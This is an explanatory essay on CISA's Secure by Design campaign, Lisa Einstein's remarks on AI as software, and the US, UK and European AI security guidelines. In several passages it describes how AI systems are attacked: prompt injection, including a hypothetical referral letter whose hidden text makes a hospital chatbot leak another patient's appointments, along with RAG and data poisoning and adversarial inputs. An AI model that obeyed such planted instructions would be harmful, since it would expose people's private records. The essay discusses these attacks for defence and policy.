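# Lisa Einstein on AI as Software and Secure by Design

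## 2023: CISA's Secure by Design campaign and its claim that AI is software

Lisa Einstein was the first chief artificial intelligence officer of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security agency that works to protect government networks and critical infrastructure from attack. She has degrees in physics, computer science and international policy. She joined CISA in 2022 as executive director of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, according to FedScoop's *CISA names Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer*. In its announcement, CISA says she had been its senior adviser for AI since 2023. She started as chief AI officer in the week of 1 August 2024, when Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) appeared, and resigned in February 2025.

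Einstein and her colleagues argued that AI was repeating the security failures of earlier software, and that its developers should build security in from the start and take responsibility for what happens to their customers. Others at CISA had made this argument in 2023, as part of the agency's Secure by Design campaign, before she held its top AI post.

CISA has little power to compel software makers. It can direct federal agencies to fix flaws in their own systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *DHS’s Cybersecurity Mission* explains, but its dealings with private companies rest mostly on consent. The statute on its duties, in the text on govinfo, makes it responsible for coordinating a national effort to protect critical infrastructure and for giving owners and operators technical help "upon request". It leads voluntary partnerships across 16 infrastructure sectors, from banking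 to water, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* notes that results often depend on whether private firms are willing to take part and invest. One exception is a rule on reporting cyber incidents under a 2022 law, which CISA was still finalising in September 2026, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. That rule would not govern how companies write software. The agency's place in AI policy is also insecure. The White House left it out of a new AI task force, as Geller (2026) reported in November 2026 in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

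### The problem: makers ship the flaws, customers carry the cost

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, gave the campaign's diagnosis in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 February 2023. Easterly (2023) argued that intrusions by foreign states and criminals are a symptom of unsafe products. Companies release software with dozens, hundreds or thousands of defects, then issue fixes that each customer has to install before an attacker exploits the defects. The work falls hardest on households and small organisations, which know least about the threat and have the least money to spend on it. Her examples of the damage include a school district that had to close, a hospital that cancelled a patient's surgery, and a 160-year-old college that closed permanently after a ransomware attack.

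Easterly borrowed the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes people breaking their own safety rules so often that they stop noticing. Easterly saw the same habit in "Patch Tuesday", the monthly release of security fixes that the industry treats as routine.

She mainly compared software to cars. For the first half of the twentieth century, people blamed crashes on bad drivers. Later, makers fitted seatbelts and airbags as standard, and no buyer today would expect to pay extra for them. Easterly said that when attackers break into a company, critics still blame it for not installing a patch and seldom ask why the product needed so many. The analogy is awkward for CISA because Easterly credited regulation with a significant part in making cars safer, and her agency had no such power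 over software. She called regulation one tool but "not a panacea", and said the government as a whole could also use its purchasing power. Congress could stop makers from disclaiming liability by contract, while shielding companies that develop their products securely from lawsuits.

### Three principles for software makers

On 13 April 2023, CISA and nine other American and foreign agencies published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. A longer version, backed by 18 organisations, followed in October. Both versions use two terms throughout. A product is secure by design if its maker treats the customer's security as a core business goal from before development begins until the end of the product's life. It is secure by default if it is safe to use as delivered, with the most important protections already on and no extra charge for them.

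The first principle asks makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, meaning what happens to customers' systems and data in use, rather than which security features the product offers. Default passwords are the simplest example. If a maker ships every device with the same password and tells buyers in the manual to change it, many will not, and attackers know the password. A maker who owns the outcome ships no default password. Easterly had given figures that show how much defaults matter. Apple, which made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) the default, reported that 95% of iCloud users had it on, while Twitter reported that fewer than 3% of its users had any form of it on. The users of the two services may differ in other ways, but differences in how careful people are seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

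Ownership also changes how a maker repairs a flaw. In the October revision of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, the agencies describe a maker who fixes one place where a program fails to clean up user input, only for attackers to find the same fault elsewhere in the program. The agencies want makers to remove the whole class of flaw across the product.

The second principle is "radical transparency and accountability." Easterly praised Microsoft for publishing that only about a quarter of its enterprise customers used multi-factor authentication, a poor figure that outsiders could not otherwise have known. In the paper, the agencies also ask companies for complete and accurate CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own identifier, so that customers can look up whether a product has it. The agencies warn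 against treating a high CVE count as a bad sign, since a company that tests its code carefully will find and report more flaws.

The third principle makes senior executives responsible for product security, because they decide how a company weighs security against cost and speed. A company could, for example, hold regular leadership meetings on product security or use promotion criteria that reward teams for secure work.

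The agencies wrote that secure-by-design products would still have vulnerabilities, that development might cost more, and that smaller makers might struggle. The standard was also loosely defined. In December, the podcast notes for *Three CISA Senior Advisers on Secure by Design* (Rosenzweig, Cable and colleagues, 2023) still opened with the observation that "secure by design" means different things to different people. The guests were three of the campaign's staff, not including Einstein.

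### Lai and Spring: AI is a type of software

CISA applied the campaign to AI in a blog post on 18 August 2023, written by Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser. Four days later, OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023) summarized the post and presented it alongside Easterly's February speech.

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring complained that talk about AI often "swirls with mysticism". They argue that AI is a type of software system. It processes data and uses statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, though they note that this is strictly true only of machine learning. They accept that working this way can make AI very powerful, but they still consider it software.

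Lai and Spring argue that if AI is software, the security community's existing expectations for designing and testing software, handling flaws and incidents, and retiring old systems apply to it too. They write that AI engineers have avoided much of this and so taken on technical debt, the extra work created later by shortcuts that let a team deliver sooner. They expect the debt to grow as the pressure to adopt AI grows. Borrowing a phrase, they call AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, because shortcuts in AI take even more work to fix later than shortcuts in other software. They don't measure how much debt has built up, so this claim rests on their judgement, though their demands show which shortcuts they had in mind.

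One concerns the files developers use to store and share trained models. Some file formats can hold program code as well as the model's numbers, so anyone who opens a file from a stranger may run the stranger's code. Lai and Spring want the systems that read model files to guard against this.

They want the same systems to use memory-safe languages. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer must keep each operation within its proper part of memory, and a mistake can let an attacker take control. Languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent most of these mistakes. Easterly had said that memory errors made up about two-thirds of known software vulnerabilities, and that Google had found none in Android's Rust code.

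AI developers should also issue CVE identifiers for flaws in their products, as other software makers do. Without one, a hospital that runs a flawed AI tool has no standard way to learn of the flaw. A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a product, should cover AI models and everything they depend on, including data. If a widely shared model or data set turns out to be corrupt, a company with an SBOM can check whether its products contain it.

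The strength of the post is that each of these demands addresses a known kind of failure with a known remedy, which AI developers could have adopted immediately without any new science.

### Why ordinary security comes first

Lai and Spring then address the objection that AI has weaknesses of its own. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on the learned part of a system, such as corrupted training data or inputs made to mislead the model. In their example of a misleading input, an attacker can alter what a system sees so that a car misbehaves on the road or security camera software overlooks an object.

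An attacker who wants the camera software to miss an intruder could find a visual pattern that the model fails to recognise as a person. The attacker could also break into the server that runs the model, perhaps through an old flaw that the operator never patched, and then replace the model or delete the alert. Both attacks produce the same false output. Attackers already have well-practised methods for breaking into servers, so an operator gains very little by making the model hard to fool while leaving the server open. Lai and Spring conclude that problems specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

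They concede that such problems remain. Misleading inputs resemble a familiar flaw, the failure to check what a user submits, but they are "practically different". A program can check that a date field holds a date, but it has no comparable rule for detecting a photograph altered to deceive the model. Data management in AI also differs from expected practice elsewhere, and some security practices will need additions. Privacy is harder still, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a finished model. They write that a risk-neutral policy, one that adds no special margin of caution, would restrict access to any model as tightly as access to the data behind it. This would rule out most public uses of a model that a hospital has trained on patient records.

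The claim that AI is software shows that ordinary security is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Every AI system depends on servers, code libraries and user accounts that attackers can break into like any others. But in the camera example, the person with the deceptive pattern can still walk past undetected even if the operator has patched every server and met every demand in the post. The camera records a valid image and the program runs without error, yet the model misses the intruder. The fault is in what the model learned, so engineers can't find a line of code to correct.

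The ranking also assumes that breaking into a system is easier than fooling its model. That is often true, but fooling the model may be easier wherever strangers can freely feed the system inputs. One of the uses of AI that Lai and Spring list is the email spam filter. A spammer can attack it with misleading input, rewording a message until the filter lets it through, without having to break into the server.

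Some critics reject the premise that AI is software. *AI Is Not Software*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, grants that people create and run AI with software but holds that it is a different type of thing. A search engine retrieves an existing photograph, while an image generator makes a new one. A reader's comment on the essay draws a better distinction between a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which are data, and the ordinary software needed to run them. With weights, unlike ordinary software, one cannot expect that a developer wrote each feature on purpose and can patch the faulty function. The critics are right about the weights, but Lai and Spring's case survives because it needs only the surrounding system to be software.

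The choice of word still mattered in practice. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* argues that how AI is framed can shape policy agendas and affect how well legal frameworks work. Describing AI as software implies that it is a product with a maker, and CISA already had a view of makers' responsibilities to their customers.

### The agency's position before it was Einstein's

Easterly had drawn the parallel before Lai and Spring did. Cybersecurity Dive reported that at Hack the Capitol earlier in 2023, she blamed the state of cybersecurity on companies that put speed and features first, and warned against making some of the same mistakes with AI. But in an April talk, summarised in the National Press Foundation's *CISA Chief* (2023), she had compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns how to secure AI and the other what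 it might do, but the nuclear comparison suggests more caution, because someone who took it seriously would hardly stop at patching and safe defaults.

The October revision of the Secure by Design paper states that its three principles apply to all AI systems, though some practices may need changes. In November CISA (2023) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*. In a set of answers about the roadmap, CISA compared the security problems of AI to those of earlier software whose makers had left the burden on customers. Axios wrote that Einstein helped craft the roadmap, while her Stanford HAI biography, *Lisa Einstein*, credits her with leading its development and implementation. At a hearing that December, Swalwell (2023), a Democratic congressman, welcomed CISA's decision to fit AI into existing work on secure by design and SBOMs rather than start afresh.

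On 27 November 2023, the day agencies from 18 countries endorsed joint guidelines for secure AI, Easterly put the argument most bluntly in an interview that Fox News carried. She said people had come to accept products that ship full of flaws for customers to patch. "We can't live in that world with AI," she said, because it was too powerful and moving too fast. Lai and Spring had asked developers to treat AI like other software because it is software, whereas Easterly argued that releasing flawed products and patching them later would do more harm with AI than with other software.

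## November 2023: the CISA–NCSC Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

In November 2023 CISA published its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence, a plan for its own work on AI. Later that month, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development for anyone who develops AI systems. Stanford HAI credits Einstein with the roadmap but not the Guidelines, which list only organisations as authors.

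CISA (2023) released its AI roadmap on 14 November, two weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The roadmap has five "lines of effort": the agency would use AI in its own work, help others adopt AI that is secure by design, protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, work with other agencies and foreign partners, and hire and train people who understand AI.

The second line of effort extends the Secure by Design campaign to AI. CISA planned to check whether the tools that produce SBOMs could cover AI software, and to add AI flaws to the National Vulnerability Database. It also planned to take one AI flaw through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before it becomes public. This would test the claim that AI is software, because coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker can fix the flaw.

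CISA planned to judge this work by how widely organisations followed its guidance. That standard was less demanding than the one it applied to software companies, which it asked to take responsibility for what happened to their customers. The agency admitted in the roadmap that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find.

Under the fourth line of effort, CISA promised to write AI security guidance with foreign partners. The Guidelines came out 13 days later.

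### Authors and contributors

NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* appeared on 27 November under the names of 23 agencies and ministries. According to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC led the work and agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, including those of every G7 member, Chile, Nigeria and Singapore. Lindy Cameron, the NCSC's chief executive, had warned in June against adding security to AI systems as an afterthought, an argument CISA also made.

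Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the guidelines. Most were companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the rest were universities and research institutes. The companies' involvement probably made the advice more practical. It also let the firms that would carry the responsibility help describe it. The agencies list the contributors but don't explain what each one did, so outsiders can't tell how much influence the companies had.

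The Guidelines prioritize the three Secure by Design principles: ownership of customers' security outcomes, radical transparency, and leadership that treats security as a business goal. The agencies concede that following these principles takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but argue that it avoids expensive redesigns later. In its announcement, CISA stressed that the Guidelines cover all types of AI systems, not only the most advanced models.

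### Software with new kinds of weakness

The agencies define a model as a software component that lets a computer recognise patterns in data without a human programming the rules. Under this definition, even the learned part of an AI system is software, which goes further than Lai and Spring's argument required. But the agencies also write that AI systems have "novel security vulnerabilities" on top of the familiar ones.

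The guidelines give two examples of attacks on AI systems. In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data or user feedback from which a model learns. Such attacks can make a model misclassify inputs, let users take unauthorized actions, or extract sensitive information about the model.

Lai and Spring had argued in August that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, but in November the agencies asked developers to consider those weaknesses alongside standard threats from the start. This qualifies the claim that AI is software, since a developer who ran only the usual software checks would miss both of the agencies' examples.

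Lai and Spring had mostly asserted that AI builds up technical debt faster than other software. The agencies also gave reasons for this claim, citing rapid development and a lack of well-established protocols and interfaces. Their tone was milder, though, and they wrote that technical debt, like financial debt, is "not inherently bad" if developers manage it from the earliest stages.

### Practices for the four stages of an AI system's life

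At the design stage, developers should first confirm that the task calls for AI. They should then assess how users and society would be affected if an attacker took over an AI component or it behaved unexpectedly. If the component can trigger actions, such as changing files, they should restrict which ones. This restriction is especially valuable against attacks that have no reliable remedy. For example, an attacker who fools a chatbot can't use it to delete files if it has no permission to delete them.

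During development, companies should hold suppliers of models and data to the same standards as other software suppliers, and have an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier fails to meet them. They should also document where training data came from, what the model is for and how it is likely to fail. The agencies want the same care for prompts, including a developer's standing instructions to a model, because changing a prompt can change the system's behavior as much as changing its code.

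Before deployment, developers should test the system's security, for instance by red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They should also publish a cryptographic hash of each model file as soon as they finish training the model. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and altering the file almost certainly changes the hash. A customer who recomputes the hash and gets the same result knows that nobody has tampered with the model since training. The check can't reveal poisoned training data, because the poisoning happened before the developer computed the hash.

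Once a system is running, the agencies want its provider to log inputs and monitor outputs for both gradual and sudden changes. They also want automatic updates by default, which is standard advice for software but harder to follow with AI, because a new version of a model may fix a security flaw and also answer ordinary questions differently. The agencies therefore suggest that providers treat major updates as new versions and let customers try them in advance.

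### Who answers for a component

In the simplest division of responsibility, a provider builds and maintains the system, and a user gives it inputs and receives outputs. The agencies note that this describes fewer and fewer products, because providers increasingly build on other companies' models, data and remote services. This makes it hard for customers to tell who is responsible for security.

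The agencies say that providers of AI components should take responsibility for security outcomes further down the supply chain, because users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to understand or address the risks. They count as users any companies that build someone else's AI component into their own product. Providers should put protections in place where possible and make the most secure setting the default. Where they can't remove a risk, they should tell users further down the chain what risks they and their own customers are accepting, and advise them on using the component safely.

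The duty to warn conflicts somewhat with the rest of Secure by Design. CISA's campaign had criticised makers who ship a default password and tell buyers in the manual to change it. A model company that can't prevent prompt injection, and says so in its documentation, is also giving its customers a known danger with a warning, although the password's maker could easily have removed the danger. If many of AI's weaknesses can't be fixed, much of the rule will consist of warnings.

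### A hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot that answers questions and books appointments. A software vendor built the chatbot on a larger AI company's language model. When a patient writes, the chatbot sends the model the message and any records it needs, then returns the reply.

The model company provides a component, so the rule makes it responsible for outcomes all the way down to the hospital and its patients. It should test the model against attacks before release, secure the vendor's connection to the model, and set safe defaults. If it can't stop the model from following instructions hidden in a document, it should tell the vendor. It might, for example, advise the vendor to give the model access only to the records a given conversation requires.

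The vendor is both a user of the model and a provider to the hospital. It should assess the model company's security before building on its product. It should then restrict what the chatbot can do, test the finished system, and give the hospital good audit logs at no extra charge. It also has to pass on the model company's warnings and state clearly which parts of security the hospital must handle.

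The hospital has the least responsibility, because the agencies address the Guidelines mainly to providers. It should follow the vendor's advice and manage whatever the vendor leaves to it, such as staff accounts. Since a breach could expose medical records, all three should treat the risk as critical.

Now suppose someone sends the hospital a referral letter containing hidden text, and the text makes the chatbot reveal another patient's appointments. The model company had warned the vendor about such attacks, but the vendor had connected the chatbot to every patient's calendar because the hospital wanted its receptionists to use it too. The vendor looks most at fault, since it could have limited each conversation to one patient's data. But under the rule, the model company is also responsible for the hospital's outcome, and the agencies give no method for dividing responsibility between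 two providers.

It is also unclear how much the model company had to do before it could rely on a warning. The agencies ask for protections "where possible", but a company could nearly always do more by spending more or making its model less useful.

A deeper difficulty is that the hospital and the model company each lack knowledge the other has. The agencies place responsibility on the model company because the hospital can't examine how the model works. But the model company can't see how the hospital uses the model, and may not know that it has access to patients' calendars. The vendor knows most about how the parts fit together, yet the agencies class it among the users who usually can't assess the component they have bought, even though they also ask it to assess the supplier.

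The hospital could itself count as a provider if it commissioned the chatbot and put its own name on it. The agencies define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name.

### The objection that the Guidelines only recommend

None of the three parties is required to follow the Guidelines. At their release, Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, called them a historic agreement that developers "must invest" in protecting customers. Chris Hughes, chief security adviser at the software security firm Endor Labs and a cyber innovation fellow at CISA, said in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* that they were "just a recommendation" and, by his count, used the word "should" 51 times.

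Hughes expected the Guidelines to have much less effect than regulation. Security costs money and slows companies down, and when revenue depends on reaching the market quickly, people tend not to do what isn't required. He saw an argument that binding rules are better for consumers' security and privacy, since they force companies to take care. But he said that compliance can be cumbersome and bureaucratic, and can shut out younger companies with new ideas. He hoped that some suppliers would follow the Guidelines voluntarily and use their security to win customers.

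That hope conflicts with the reasoning behind the responsibility rule. If a hospital can't judge how secure a chatbot is, it can't reliably choose the more secure one, and the vendor that spent more on security simply has a more expensive product. An independent way to check vendors' claims would help. Hughes's worry about younger companies is reasonable, especially since the agencies themselves say secure design takes significant resources. But it affects how lawmakers should write the rules more than whether they should write any, because they could place the heaviest duties on the large companies that supply the models.

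### The UK code and the European standard

In January 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which builds on the Guidelines. The code sets out 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the secure disposal of models and data. DSIT reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed the plan.

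DSIT justifies a separate code for AI by saying that AI has "distinct differences to software", including data poisoning and prompt injection. This need not conflict with CISA's position, because the department also tells readers to treat the code as an addendum to its code for software in general, so it builds on ordinary security. It warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers apply the controls.

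For example, in one of the additions, DSIT asks developers to record the source of public training data, including the web address and the date they collected it. DSIT expects that developers will discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. When someone later reports that attackers had tampered with a website, the developer can use the record to check whether the model was trained on the tampered version.

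The code also divides the work more clearly than the Guidelines do. DSIT distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who deploy one in their own infrastructure. In the hospital example, the model company and the vendor are both developers and the hospital is probably the operator, though the vendor may also be an operator if it runs the chatbot for the hospital. Developers who can't resolve a threat must tell operators about it, and operators must tell the people who use the system. The hospital also has to test the chatbot with the developers' support before deploying it, and keep logs afterwards.

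This moves some of the burden back to the customer, but it is realistic, since only the hospital knows how its staff will use the product. CISA has accepted the same point, and its publications include *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, later guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA and others for organisations that run AI developed elsewhere. DSIT asks developers and operators to help end-users and others affected by an incident to limit the harm, and to agree the process in their contracts with end-users, but the code doesn't specify who should pay after a breach.

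DSIT had always meant the code to become an international standard, and it announced in its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) that it would submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI (2025) published a first version in April 2025, with the 13 principles broken down into 72 provisions. The full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December. It keeps the 13 principles and lists the Guidelines among its references. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

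ETSI has also written a method for assessing whether a system conforms to the standard. This partly solves the problem with Hughes's hope, because a hospital that can't examine a chatbot's security can still require conformity before buying it and have an independent assessor check.

### What is binding at the end of 2026

The Guidelines and the UK code remain voluntary. The ETSI standard uses "shall" in many sentences, but these bind only those who choose to conform or promise to do so in a contract. A European standard can gain legal weight when it supports a particular EU law, but EVS's entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for the ETSI standard.

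The Guidelines could indirectly acquire some legal force in the United States. Many state and federal laws already require companies to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures, without specifying what that means for AI. In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised developers to compare their practices with the Guidelines because regulators might treat them as the baseline. If regulators did, a company that ignored the Guidelines could be breaking those laws.

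The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act, but has postponed the most relevant ones, the duties for high-risk systems, which include cybersecurity. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amending regulation that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2028 to AI embedded in products that other EU laws regulate. Medical devices belong to the later group. A chatbot that only books appointments may fall into neither group.

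Britain is moving towards legislation. On 12 October 2026, the government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and other essential services from AI risks. A week later it tabled an amendment on AI security incidents, with details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported four days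 later that the bill was still going through Parliament.

In its October 2026 budget, the British government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, after years of reliance on voluntary codes. The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and ministers have not yet said whether they are considering lawsuits by customers, legal duties on vendors, or both.

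## 2024: what Lisa Einstein argued as CISA's head of AI

Einstein made only a few short public remarks on AI and software security, most of them in the second half of 2024. She argued that companies neglect ordinary security in AI products, as CISA had been saying since 2023. She also argued that AI coding tools learn from code written by programmers who neglected security, a point Lai and Spring had not made in their post.

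### Her remarks from May to October

Einstein was still CISA's senior adviser on AI when she spoke at a summit on 6 May 2024, a date given in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Google Cloud’s CISO Phil Venables and Mandiant CEO Kevin Mandia to Headline*. The alliance, an industry body that promotes good practice in cloud security, later released her session with Caleb Sima, who chaired the alliance's AI safety work, as *CISA AI Roadmap Fireside Chat with Lisa Einstein and Caleb Sima* (2024).

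When CISA appointed her chief AI officer on 1 August, Einstein said that AI tools could speed up the agency's work, but that people would benefit only if "we all work together" to put safety, security and trustworthiness first. She told Axios that she wanted everyone at CISA to understand their part in AI security. Both remarks describe a shared duty, whereas the Secure by Design campaign had put the main burden on software makers.

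She was more critical of companies five days later at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to SiliconANGLE's *Defense leads in race to secure AI* (2024), she worried that people were "rushing to get AI products to market without safety and security testing". She added that people were unclear about how to bring security in. *CISA, DARPA officials see cyber advantages among the risks* (Mitchell, 2024) reported that speakers at the summit also discussed how AI could help secure data and systems.

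Other speakers at the conference gave her worry some support. Researchers from the security firm Wiz described how they broke into the model repositories of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP and reached millions of public and private models. They could also have tampered with the data. The companies fixed the flaws once Wiz reported them, as one would expect if AI products fail in the same way as other online services. But Rich Harang of Nvidia described a different kind of weakness. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model looks up documents before it answers, and anyone who can alter those documents can poison the answers. Harang said that "this is just how RAG works" and advised companies to limit what such systems can read.

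Einstein made her clearest statements at two events in Washington on 9 October 2024. One was the Predict 2024 conference, where she joined the panel "Strengthening National Security Through AI", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts*. She said that day that AI tools are "not magic" and that AI was "echoing previous generations of software security issues". She added that models learn to write code from the work of people who had not prioritized security. She also doubted that a tool could fix software assurance, the work of establishing that software is free of exploitable flaws and does what it should.

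The remark about echoes closely matches a sentence on CISA's AI page, *Artificial Intelligence*: the security challenges of AI "parallel cybersecurity challenges associated with previous generations of software". The sentence goes back to the November 2023 roadmap that Einstein helped write. Harrison (2024) used the same verb as Einstein in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a CISA slide deck dated 15 August, heading one slide "AI security risks echo traditional software risks" and the next "AI is Powerful Software". So Einstein was repeating an agency position, though she may have helped to form it.

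Einstein mentioned only the resemblance, however, and left out the part of CISA's sentence that blames the manufacturers. None of her quoted remarks from 2024 contains the words "AI is software" or "secure by design", although she may have used them in parts of her talks that nobody quoted. Her colleagues did use them. In January, Spring and Stanley (2024) put "Generative AI is Software" at the top of a slide in *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI*.

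### Ordinary flaws in AI products

Einstein's first claim concerns products that contain AI. Harrison's slides list incidents of the kind Einstein probably had in mind. A bug in an open-source component exposed ChatGPT users' payment data. In the last week of December 2022, attackers compromised a dependency of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. Neither incident involved fooling a model, and both could have happened to a company that sold no AI. Harrison also lists a prompt injection attack on GPT-4, which fits this pattern less well.

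These cases support the claim that AI companies need ordinary security. They don't show how often AI products fail compared with other new software, and Einstein gave no figures on that. The closest figures at Black Hat came from Dave DeWalt, who runs the investment firm NightDragon and estimated that investors had put $67 billion into AI over the previous year and about $300 million into securing it. As a security investor, DeWalt has an interest in pointing out this gap, and much of the security that AI companies buy is not specific to AI.

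### Old flaws in code that AI writes

Her second claim is much broader because it covers software that contains no AI. A company that makes accounting software may never put a model in its product, but if its programmers use an AI assistant, the patterns the assistant tends to produce end up in the code. A model learns to write code by predicting what comes next in a huge body of existing programs. If programmers have often handled a task carelessly, careless code is a likely output.

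Veracode (2025), which sells code-scanning tools, tested how often this happens in its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. It gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript. In each task, the model completed code that could be written securely or insecurely, and Veracode scanned the result for a known type of flaw. The models introduced the flaw in 45% of cases. Larger and newer models did no better on security than the others, although they were better at writing working code.

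The results varied widely by type of flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Models avoided this flaw in about 80% of the relevant tasks. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser, and models avoided this flaw in only about 14%.

Vero, Mündler, Chibotaru and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding test in *BaxBench*. They gave models 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of small web applications, then ran real attacks on the programs. The best model produced a working program in 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. A programmer who only checks whether the code runs would accept these vulnerable programs too.

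Both studies support Einstein's prediction that AI would reproduce familiar flaws, but neither tests her explanation. To test it, researchers would have to train similar models on secure and insecure code and compare them. The difference between the two kinds of flaw fits her account, since textbooks have taught a standard defence against SQL injection for years and it presumably appears many times in models' training data. Missing context could also explain the difference, because whether a program needs protection against cross-site scripting often depends on where its data came from, and a model can't determine that from a fragment of the program. The studies didn't give human programmers the same tasks, so they don't show that AI makes software worse. They are also more than a year old, and models have become much better at programming since then.

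Under CISA's principles, the accounting company would be responsible for flaws in the code it ships, whether its own staff or a model wrote that code.

### What CISA learned from testing AI tools

Einstein's caution about tools had a basis in her own work. Axios reported that she led a trial, required by President Biden's executive order on AI, of AI products for finding security flaws. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, from late 2023 to early 2024 a team compared AI products, mainly newer ones built on language models, with products that did not use AI. The team used them in security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. It limited the trial to tasks with a clear, testable definition of accuracy and to products available by the end of 2023.

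The Department of Homeland Security delivered CISA's report on the trial to the White House on 26 July 2024. CISA found that AI was most useful as a supplement to existing tools. In some cases, analysts needed a lot of time to learn a new product and gained almost nothing from it. Some AI tools were also unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. The published summary omits detection rates and product names, so outsiders can't tell whether a few poor products explain the findings. Still, the findings suggest that the phrase "not magic" was based on experience.

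The CISA pilot's findings describe the products of 2023, and the agency's practice has since changed. *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026) cites a Reuters report that one of the agency's teams is running Anthropic's Mythos model on federal source code and has found multiple vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive has described cheaper open-source systems that can find and repair bugs, which came out of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a trial today, AI would probably rate well above "supplement" for reading source code, though the CISA pilot also covered assessments of live networks, which is a different task.

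### Rehearsing an AI incident

CISA also prepared for the failure of AI products already in use. On 13 June 2024 it held a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to an invented emergency. CISA reported that more than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI system, and the participants worked out who would share what information with whom. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry for joint planning and response, ran the exercise, and Axios credits Einstein with facilitating it.

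The company Scale AI hosted a second exercise in September. This one included operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems, and they tried out a draft guide to sharing information, as CISA explains in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. In January 2025 CISA published the finished guide, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. It describes how companies can voluntarily report incidents and flaws in AI systems, and what CISA may do with a report.

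The blogger josephtlucas, apparently a participant, praised the first exercise but doubted that the planners had found the right problem. In *Thoughts*, the blogger argues that "information sharing" is too broad a goal for a group that brings together competitors, customers, suppliers and agencies with very different powers. Companies may already have enough channels and stay silent because they think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits. A playbook that explains the channel would not change those risks or benefits. The blogger also asks whether an AI security incident differs from any other, and suspects that hospitals and banks could adapt their existing arrangements. That is close to Einstein's view, and it raises the question of why CISA should write a separate playbook for AI. The best answer is that responders need some new facts, such as which model a product used and what data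 that model was trained on, even when the rest of the procedure stays the same.

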